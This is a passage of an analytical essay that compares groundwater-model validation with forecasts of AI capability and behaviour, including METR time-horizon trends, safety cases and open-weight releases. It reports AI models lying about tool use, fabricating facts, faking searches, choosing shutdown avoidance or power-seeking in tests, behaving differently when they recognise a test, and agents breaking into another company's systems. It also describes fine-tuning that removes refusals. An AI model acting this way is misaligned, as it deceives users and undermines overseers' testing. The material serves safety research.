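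Refsgaard and Knudsen (1996), in *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, kept the word "validation" but narrowed its meaning. For them, a modeller validates a model of a particular site by showing that its predictions outside the calibration period fall within acceptable limits of error. They compared three river-flow models on three catchments in Zimbabwe. With at least a year of calibration data, all three did equally well, so this easier test gave no reason to prefer one over another. In the harder test, which allowed no calibration, the models that represented differences within a catchment did marginally better.

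Refsgaard (2007), in *Hydrological Modelling and River Basin Management*, defended this narrower use with a distinction from Popper. Nobody can check every case of a law of nature, because it covers all places and times. But a hydrologist can fully check a statement about a finite set of cases in a limited region and period, such as "The model was within one metre in these 20 wells from 2010 to 2020." Refsgaard agreed with Oreskes and colleagues that nobody can validate a model without restriction, and said that modellers should always state the conditions and accuracy when they call a model validated.

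The distinction justifies calling a model valid for the years already checked, but it gives less support to forecasts. The claim "The model will be within one metre in these wells until 2040" also covers a finite set of cases, but nobody can check them all before 2040. Until then, anyone who uses the model must assume that the tested conditions will continue, so Hume's problem of induction still applies.

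Parker asks whether a model is adequate for a purpose, meaning that someone who uses it in a given way and under given circumstances is very likely to achieve a stated goal. For instance, forecasters might want to know whether a hurricane will push the sea above a dangerous level within the next 48 hours. A model with large errors can be adequate for this if the errors reliably offset each other. She distinguishes such reliability from a single success, which may be luck. The ammunition plant's model succeeded once, despite its faulty hydraulic properties.

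Modelers can test a model's adequacy directly, by trying it on a sample of the uses in question, or indirectly, by trying it on something similar. Testing a model of a reactor accident directly is undesirable, but its owners could check how well it simulates other materials spreading in other places. Parker points out that success over simple terrain gives only weak support if the land around the reactor is rugged. Evidence about how a model is built also counts. A climate model that does not represent currents and mixing within the ocean cannot show how they will change, and this is clear without running it.

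Climate scientists already judge some models by how well they suit a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (Parker, 2022) describes a case in which they excluded certain models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to standards of this kind. The hydrologist Chin-Fu Tsang had proposed validating models for a particular process, site or range of use, and accepted that modellers might have to relax the required accuracy if the data could not support it. Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable, and noted that a model "adequate" for showing compliance with a regulation is only as useful as the regulation. These objections are good reasons to settle the purpose and the tolerable error before the test, and to involve the people who bear the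 risk, but they do not justify testing a model without a purpose.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy may be a poor standard for processed data when one group produces the data and another uses them, because the producers may not know the users' purpose. An archived groundwater model could raise a similar difficulty, since its builders may have tested it for a question quite different from the later user's.

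The hydrologist Keith Beven asks why a model should survive rejection. In his approach, the modeller sets limits on acceptable error, runs many versions of the model, discards those that exceed the limits and forecasts with all the rest. Andréassian quotes him as expecting an evolving collection of acceptable models rather than a single best one. This keeps disagreement between models visible, but Beven concedes that few rules exist for deciding what counts as "fit" or "purpose", and very generous limits would let almost any model survive. He and Peter Young also offered advice on terminology in *A guide to good practice in modeling semantics for authors and referees* (2013), though they did not expect everyone to agree.

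Andréassian distinguishes between explaining and predicting in his definition of validation. Following the ecologist Hal Caswell, he accepts that a model can be validated as a predictor even if it has been refuted as a theory. Ptolemy's astronomy is a fair example. He requires predictive tests to use measurements that were not used in calibration, and would prefer some tests to make the model extrapolate further.

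Hydrologists can check short forecasts repeatedly, so they can judge a model's predictions separately from its explanation of how the aquifer works. This separation is harder to maintain for a century-long forecast. Nobody can test that forecast in time, so most of the reason for believing it has to come from the model's explanation.

### Klemeš's four tests

In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (1986), Klemeš matched the difficulty of the test to the difficulty of the model's task. He designed his four levels of testing for models of river flow.

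| Test | Calibrate on | Test on | Relevant task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | One period | Another period in the same basin | More of the same |
| Proxy-basin | One basin | A neighbouring basin | A basin without records |
| Differential split-sample | Dry years, for example | Wet years in the same basin | A changed climate or land use |
| Proxy-basin differential | Dry years in one basin | Wet years in a neighbouring basin | Changed conditions in a basin without records |

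In a differential test of a groundwater model, periods of light and heavy pumping can take the place of dry and wet years. Such tests matter because new stresses may bring into play processes that had little effect during calibration. Broderick and colleagues (2016) report that in river-flow studies using such tests, the fitted parameters depended on the weather of the calibration period, which had activated some processes more than others. A modeller who tests only on similar weather will not notice this dependence.

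Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012) extended the idea in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions* by applying three models to 216 Australian catchments. They divided the records into overlapping ten-year periods and tried every combination of calibration and test period. Groundwater modellers would find this hard to copy because a river rises and falls many times in a decade, whereas an aquifer's record may include only one episode of heavy pumping, or none.

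The differential test is still in use. *Assessing rainfall-runoff models for climate change* (2024) applies it to conventional and AI-based river-flow models and recommends it for building confidence in projections.

Klemeš said that his scheme contained no original ideas, and that passing its tests was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. He included the harder levels because they followed logically, although he expected modellers to avoid the tests. A client who wants such a test would therefore be wise to put it in the contract before work begins.

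### A century of heavy pumping

A hypothetical basin shows how these standards differ. It covers 1,000 square kilometres and has a storage coefficient of 0.15. For ten years, wells have removed 30 million cubic metres a year more than natural recharge replaced. The water table fell by 2 m, as a model had forecast, and the forecast was off by less than half a metre at every well.

The town now wants to triple that net withdrawal for a century. The model forecasts that the water table will fall another 60 m, which would leave water in the wells because they reach 80 m below its present level. Suppose a rival model has clay starting 40 m below today's water table, with a storage coefficient of only 0.05. In that model the water table takes about 67 years to reach the clay, then falls three times as fast. After a century it is 100 m lower, and the wells have been dry for 11 years.

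Both models give the same 2 m for the first decade, so the successful test provides no evidence for one over the other, however accurate the measurements.

| Standard | Verdict on the ten years | Verdict on the century |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation (Oreskes and colleagues) | Partly confirmed | Little support, since the conditions are new |
| Empirical adequacy (van Fraassen) | Agrees with observations so far | Unknown |
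| Accuracy at the site (Refsgaard and Knudsen) | Validated, for moderate pumping | Not validated |
| Adequacy for purpose (Parker) | Adequate for similar short forecasts | No direct test; weak indirect support |
| Rejection (Beven) | Both models survive | A fall of 60 to 100 m |
| Separate powers (Andréassian) | Validated as a predictor | Needs a harder test and a sound explanation |
| Test matched to task (Klemeš) | Passes the easiest test | Needs a differential test |

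None of these standards would let the town treat the ten-year match as proof that its wells are safe. They differ on whether the model counts as "validated" for the first decade, which hardly matters to the town, and on what the town should do next. Under Refsgaard and Knudsen's definition, the town's question lies outside the tested range. Under Parker's approach, the town would examine how the model was built, and so would check whether anyone has drilled below 40 m. Under Beven's, it would get a range of predictions that includes dry wells, but only if somebody has thought of the clay.

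Even a differential test could miss the fault. If the record had included five years at triple the net withdrawal, both models would have forecast a fall of 3 m over that period, and both would have passed. The relevant condition is the depth of the water table, which a few years of faster pumping would barely change. Modellers have to vary the condition that might expose the fault, which is difficult when they do not know what the fault is.

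Suppose a driller then finds the clay. Andréassian could say that the first model remains validated as a predictor for the decade but is refuted as an explanation. By Parker's standard, the town could keep using it for a 20-year forecast, because both models give a fall of 12 m, but not for a forecast of the whole century. A single verdict on "the model" would therefore be unhelpful. The town has also learned more about the distant future from the borehole than from ten years of accurate water levels.

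### Complexity and long forecasts

Adding the clay to the model creates a difficulty that Oreskes calls the complexity paradox. The more processes modellers include to make a model more realistic, the harder it is to know whether a test of it means anything. The town's modellers would need the depth, extent and storage coefficient of the clay, and they could not get any of these from the first decade of water levels. Oreskes cites O'Neill's 1973 study of ecological models, in which extra variables reduced systematic bias but increased uncertainty, because each variable had its own measurement error.

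The extra uncertainty can be useful. The simple model gave the town a precise answer that might have been wrong by 40 m. A model with poorly known clay would give a wide range, which would show the town that it needs to drill. Oreskes warns that people may trust the elaborate model more because it looks realistic, when they ought to trust its single best estimate less.

Oreskes also argues that long-range forecasts do not advance scientific understanding, because nobody can compare them with the outcome. She recommends that scientists test models with short-term predictions and give policymakers "what if" scenarios instead of specific long-range predictions. Scenarios remove one source of error, since the modeller no longer has to guess how much people will pump. But "if the town triples its net withdrawal, the water table will fall by 60 m" is still a prediction, and it will be wrong if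 the model leaves out the clay.

Oreskes's own example shows the limits of scenarios. In spring 1997 the National Weather Service issued two outlooks for the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota. One assumed no further rain or snow and gave a crest of 47.5 feet, while the other assumed some and gave 49. These were "what if" scenarios, but local officials treated them as facts, and the town prepared for 51 feet. The river reached 54.11 feet and caused $1–2 billion of damage. Oreskes suggests that a plain warning to prepare for unprecedented flooding might have served the town better. It might have, but levee builders would still have had to decide how high to build. An estimate of the chance that the river would pass 51 feet would have helped them more than the warning or the two outlooks.

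## How forecasts about AI systems have compared with later events

Companies and governments also plan around forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), and some of those forecasts are now old enough to check. Capability forecasts predict what an AI system can do, such as the longest programming job it can finish, while behaviour forecasts predict what it will do in use, such as how often it will falsely report having looked something up. A good record at forecasting capability is little evidence of skill at forecasting behaviour, because a system does not do everything it is able to do.

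### METR's trend in task length

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published a widely cited capability trend in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, that took skilled people anything from one second to about 30 hours. Each model tried each task about eight times. They then fitted each model's results to the curve

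p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

The longest horizon was 59 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Since 2019, the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 212 days, or seven months. For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 104 days, or between three and four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original rate as four months, which matches neither trend.

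Kwa and colleagues did not publish a forecast for November 2026, but an auditor can calculate one from either trend:

horizon = 59 minutes × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November 2026, 611 days after the study, that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

| Assumption | Forecast | Error |
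|---|---|---|
| No change since March 2025 | 1 hour | Too low by a factor of 27 |
| Doubling every 212 days (models from 2019–25) | 7.2 hours | Too low by a factor of 3.7 |
| Doubling every four months (the press figure) | 32 hours | Too high by a factor of 1.2 |
| Doubling every 104 days (models from 2024) | 58 hours | Too high by a factor of 2.1 |

Both of the study's trends gave far better forecasts than an assumption of no change, but their forecasts differed by a factor of eight. Choosing between them was like choosing a conceptual model, and the doubling time was a parameter within that model. Kwa and colleagues gave a 95 per cent range of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time of the longer trend, which corresponds to a horizon of 5.4 to 11.7 hours in November 2026. The reported horizon of 27 hours is far above that range. As in many groundwater studies, the calculated uncertainty included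 the parameter but not the choice of model. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this, and wrote that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the results applied to real work.

They had reasons to prefer the longer trend. It explained at least 96 per cent of the variation over six years, while the recent period contained only six models. By the hydrologists' rule of thumb, six years of records are also enough for a 20-month forecast, while one year is too short. But the older records came from before developers began training models specifically to carry out long series of steps. Kwa and colleagues thought such training would probably speed up growth, though they could not rule out a one-time gain.

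The published forecast put the arrival of a 167-hour horizon, a month of human work, between late 2028 and early 2031, with 80 per cent confidence. If the 27-hour figure is comparable and the horizon doubles only every seven months from now on, it will reach 167 hours around June 2028, before that range begins.

An auditor cannot divide these errors into scenario error and model error, because the METR trend has no input for computing power, money or training methods. If developers spent more than expected, the auditor cannot rerun the forecast with the actual spending.

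### How the changed test limits the comparison

The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, which METR needed because the old ones had become almost too easy for the best models. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), METR's rule was to exclude any model with a time horizon above 16 hours when fitting its trend.

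A time horizon depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, so changing the tasks is a little like moving the observation wells between the forecast and the audit. Earlier results on the old tasks help show how much this matters. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, quotes METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5, and the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5.

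| Model and release date | Measured | 212-day trend | 104-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 2.8 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Best public model on the new tasks, November 2026 | 27 hours | 7.2 hours | 58 hours |

On the old tasks, the faster trend forecast results better for almost a year. The last two rows do not fit together well, because a rise from 12 to 27 hours between February and November would mean a doubling time of about eight months, but METR estimated 3.6 months in November. The new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, or the February figure may have been too high. If the new tasks are harder, the best models would have scored above 27 hours on the old ones, and the seven-month forecast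 was even further off than it looks.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error affected only the new tasks, the comparable figure could be from about 12 to 62 hours. The faster trend's 58 hours would then fall within that range, but the slower trend would still be too low. Doubling times, by contrast, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

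*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, argues that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. A model that has progressed from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks has not necessarily improved as much as one that has progressed from 16-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks.

The audit therefore supports the conclusion that growth outpaced the seven-month trend, but it cannot establish the exact rate. It also applies only to tasks that a computer can grade. METR's update included some tasks that require judgement, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

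### Other capability forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought her forecasts already looked much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. Even if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 35 hours at the end of December, within her range. Her March judgment was premature because it rested on a single measurement with a very wide interval.

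*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November 2026.

Whether AI progress has kept pace with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress published in April 2025, depends on the measure. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's page pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on a coding test by the end of that month, while the best score so far was about 75. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues compared the scenario with METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality was five months ahead of it. METR thought progress was about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything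 from 1.3 to 3 times.

Eleven days later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario was far too optimistic about real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, its task lengths were 111 times those that OpenAI reported from inside the company and 114 times Google's. Part of this gap may depend on who was timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's software, so an insider's ten-minute job could count as an hour or more on a test timed with outsiders. That difference alone would not explain a factor of 111. A long scenario allows many such comparisons, so its critics and defenders can each find one that suits them unless the forecaster names the main measure in advance.

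### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release, and users then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in the small sample. They had an AI write up to 100,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information and estimated the probability that each would produce a particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000.

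Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Two more such reductions give 2.25 and then 1.69, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should get a harmful answer about 2 per cent of the time. A developer who had seen no harmful answers could use this figure as a warning.

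The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute errors were below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

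Jones and colleagues also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points. A developer would most need a forecast when no instruction in the small sample had made the misaligned choice the more likely one, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points.

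The "deployment" in this study was a larger batch of requests from the same source, and no time passed between forecast and outcome. The study therefore tests extrapolation from a small sample to a large one. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when users start asking for different things.

### Forecasting what a released model will do

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI, tests forecasts of a model's misbehaviour against its behaviour in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an older model, removed the model's last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements. For GPT-5.4, the team used conversations with GPT-5.2 and compared the resulting forecasts with what GPT-5.4 did between 7 and 21 days after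 its release.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
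| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Forecasts across three releases were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. The forecast for lying about tools was almost exact, even though the rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall, but the rate rose.

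The first column of the table also serves as a no-change forecast. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but did no better overall on the statistical score the team had chosen in advance. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed substantially, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also did something close to a hydrologist's rerun, repeating the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own period of use. The change in conversations hardly affected the largest errors. These came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, which the team suspected were due to its software and has since tried to correct. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, but users' habits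 had little time to change between the two models.

The team also tried much older conversations, from a public collection called WildChat (2023 and 2024). The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the old conversations were still informative. The new models themselves wrote the replies, so this was not a forecast made years ahead.

Sample size limits what such a simulation can find. In a related study, OpenAI calculated that 100,000 conversations give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003 per cent of conversations. A million conversations would give only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in ten million.

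New kinds of use can also reveal behaviour that no earlier conversation would have shown. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that showed unwanted behaviour during limited, supervised use. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems, and METR later investigated the incident.

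### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use if it can tell them apart, whereas an aquifer behaves the same way whether or not a hydrologist is measuring it. Williams and colleagues examined this problem with GPT-5.2, using tests similar in setup to those OpenAI reports in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. They showed transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or was considering how others would judge its work.

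| Sign of recognition | Real use | Simulated use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy identifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning considers how others will judge the work | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The first row measures what the model can recognise when asked, and the other two show how often the subject comes up unprompted. Obvious clues, such as exam-style wording, seemed to explain most of the recognition. Many of the real conversations that the copies mistook for tests involved school assignments or users trying out the model's abilities.

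A forecast based on tests is weaker if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but only 0.1 per cent of tasks that it recognises as tests, and it recognises 99 per cent of tests. The measured rate is then about 0.11 per cent, roughly a ninth of the real rate. Running more of the same tests would make this figure more precise but no more accurate. Tests could also overestimate misbehaviour if a model plays along with a scenario that it takes to be fictional.

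The figures for GPT-5.2 do not show how large this effect is. The team's graders more often judged that such thoughts had influenced the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated use, but that judgement is reliable only if the written reasoning is a faithful record. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave steps out of it or learn to hide their intentions. Simulated use avoids most of the clues, which is a good reason to prefer it for estimating ordinary misbehaviour, but it is less useful for dangerous situations that seldom occur in ordinary conversations.

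### How long the record is

The METR trend can be checked over 20 months, and Cotra's forecast covers less than a year. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 reached only three weeks past its release, and those of Jones and colleagues covered no span of time. By comparison, Anderson's Arizona groundwater forecast ran for ten years before Konikow audited it.

No one appears to have published an audit of a multi-year forecast of AI behaviour. Such an audit would be hard to carry out because developers replace their models so quickly. Williams and colleagues studied four successive versions of GPT-5, all from the eight months between August 2025 and March 2026. A forecast made several years ahead would mostly concern models that did not exist when the forecaster ran the tests.

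## What the groundwater record implies for long-horizon claims about AI behaviour

Suppose a company releases an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and claims that the model will stay harmless for the next five years. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it, and the company can no longer see how people use the copies, correct them or withdraw them. A water planner whose forecast goes wrong can at least tell people to pump less, but the company's position is like that of an agency that has sealed a nuclear waste repository for good.

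### What developers and their critics have claimed

Some AI developers now plan to justify releases with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

The best-documented argument for publishing a powerful model's weights concerns gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A year later, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by training it to cause harm (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

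Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe that test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used fine-tuning (further training on selected material) to stop the model refusing dangerous requests and to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. The modified model scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model with unpublished weights, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on an outside group's biology tests. It was no better than o3 at hacking.

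OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company's safety advisers concluded that the modified gpt-oss was also below it, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This conclusion covers only what OpenAI could make the model do in 2025, which is a much narrower claim than five years without harm. Wallace and colleagues also warned that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training data were limited and their tools simple.

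*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the five-year claim. Its authors work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. They would allow full release if the remaining risk is "broadly acceptable" for the original model and for any modified version, including malicious ones. But they judge the risk against society's defences at the time of release, so it might not stay acceptable. They also say that risk estimates are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models that run only on a company's own servers, because users can undo the safety training.

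*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) rejects long-horizon claims about the behaviour of the most capable models. It proposes keeping their weights private, because a developer who publishes them can no longer intervene.

### The argument from groundwater

Oreskes and colleagues wrote that their case against verifying models of open systems "no doubt" also held for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. They made this claim in a single sentence and did not argue for it.

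In this comparison, the AI system corresponds to the aquifer, and the developer's account of how the system will behave corresponds to the groundwater model. That account depends on assumptions about future users, tools and attackers, so it is open in the same sense as a forecast that depends on future pumping.

The argument then runs as follows:

- Some groundwater forecasts failed badly, although hydrologists knew the physics and often had decades of records.
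- Forecasters of AI behaviour have weaker theory and shorter records.
- Passing today's tests does not settle how a system will behave under new conditions.
- A claim that an AI system will stay harmless for years therefore deserves less confidence than its own figures suggest.

This is an argument about confidence. It gives no reason to think that any particular model will cause harm.

### Whether the groundwater failures are a fair guide

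In Arizona, competent people fitted a model to a long record and still made a bad forecast. A developer could object that the audited forecasts are not a random sample and so exaggerate how often forecasts fail, but the argument depends only on there being one such case. The successful forecast at Silkeborg does little to support a developer's claims about AI behaviour, because the motorway's builders controlled the pumping, while a company that publishes a model's weights has almost no control over what happens next.

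Many of the errors, such as those in central Arizona and Idaho, were on the safe side, which is another objection. But the water table in southern Avra Valley fell further than forecast, and the salty water at Coachella reached some wells earlier than forecast.

A claim of harmlessness also cannot overstate the risk by much. If a developer puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1 per cent, the true chance can be at most 0.1 percentage points lower, but it can be much higher.

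### Whether AI systems are easier to study

AI developers can copy a system exactly, run the copies under thousands of different conditions and read every number inside them. Hydrologists lack these advantages and cannot, for example, pump a copy of the Phoenix basin dry to see what happens. A published model file also stays the same over time, and outsiders can test it. Casper and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek made independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones by publishing R1.

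The volume of data on AI behaviour weakens the premise about short records. A developer can gather more observations in a week than a hydrologist does in a career. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but these came from only eight months of use. Such a dataset is like a dense network of wells with a brief history, because it contains many measurements of a narrow range of conditions. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what models can do.

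AI developers can inspect all of a model's weights, but this is of limited help because nobody has an equivalent of the groundwater flow equation for turning the weights into a forecast. Casper and colleagues say that a practical theory for predicting which abilities will emerge in advanced models "remains elusive". Hydrologists have the opposite problem, since they know the flow equation but can't observe most of the rock.

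Testers also cannot run a copy of a model in surroundings that don't exist yet. A test in 2026, for example, cannot include a search tool written in 2029. Casper and colleagues point out that a little extra training and longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised, and that researchers understand this effect poorly in open-weight models.

### Whether a developer can test the new conditions in advance

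OpenAI addressed changing conditions by modifying the model itself before anyone else could. This is far better than testing only the released version, and it resembles testing an aquifer at the planned pumping rate instead of the current one. But a model, unlike an aquifer, has attackers who can keep trying modifications for years, while a tester can try only those that somebody has thought of and that the tester has the resources to make.

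Safeguards have a poor record once people other than their inventors attack them. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often say their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attacked, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. Steps and examples are different units, since one step can use several examples, but Casper and colleagues treat the gap as real. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only a few minutes and some tens of dollars to break.

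According to Tse and colleagues, users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary, harmless data. And one skilled team that removes the safeguards on purpose can republish the modified model for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, gives an example of what such a test can leave out. A biology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and then publish the new weights. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider whether that would be dangerous.

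Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to be the most durable protection, since users can't recover knowledge that a model never had, though they can still supply the material themselves. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or a paper. The developer was right that the model lacked this knowledge, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model could not help.

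AI models, unlike aquifers, can also often recognise when they are being tested, as GPT-5.2 did. If recognising a test makes them behave better, passing it supports a developer's claims about future behaviour even less than a good calibration supports a forecast for an aquifer.

### How much to discount a claim

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to turn doubt about an argument into a probability. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the chance of disaster if its reasoning is sound. Readers also have to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

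P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Ord and colleagues count an argument as sound if its theory and model are adequate for the purpose and its calculations are correct, so a sound argument can include simplifications.

Say that a safety case gives a 0.1 per cent chance of serious harm over five years. A reader thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the argument is sound and, if it is flawed, a 10 per cent chance of harm. Then

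P(harm) = 0.001 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.02575

or about 2.6 per cent, which is 26 times the stated figure. These inputs are purely illustrative. Their use is to show which of them matter.

| Change to the example | P(harm) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Stated risk of 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Chance of a flaw halved to 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Chance of harm if flawed cut to 1% | 0.3% |
| Chance of a flaw cut to 1% | 0.2% |

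A developer achieves almost nothing here by running more tests of the same kind, even if they lower the stated risk tenfold. It would do better to look for mistakes in its reasoning, or to reduce the damage a mistake would do.

#### Why the surprise rate for aquifers does not fit

The 25 per cent in the example happens to be the middle of the range that Bredehoeft gave for surprises in *The conceptualization model problem*, but this does not support the figure. His range is rough, and it counts wrong pictures of aquifers, including some that may have produced usable forecasts. There is also no reason to expect hydrologists to overlook leaky shale as often as AI developers overlook a way to modify a model. The right figure for AI could be higher or lower.

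Ord and colleagues started from retracted research papers instead. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and they treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. In the example, a 0.1 per cent chance of a flaw gives an answer of 0.11 per cent. The choice of comparison alone therefore moves the answer from 0.11 to 2.6 per cent.

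The number of steps in an argument is another rough guide to how likely it is to contain an error. Ord and colleagues examined a particle collider safety analysis that needed about 30 steps. If each of 30 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 26 per cent.

But an error in an argument does not always make its conclusion false. The collider, at Brookhaven in New York, had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument for its safety, which treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe. Anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers corrected for this and still estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

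#### Objections to the formula

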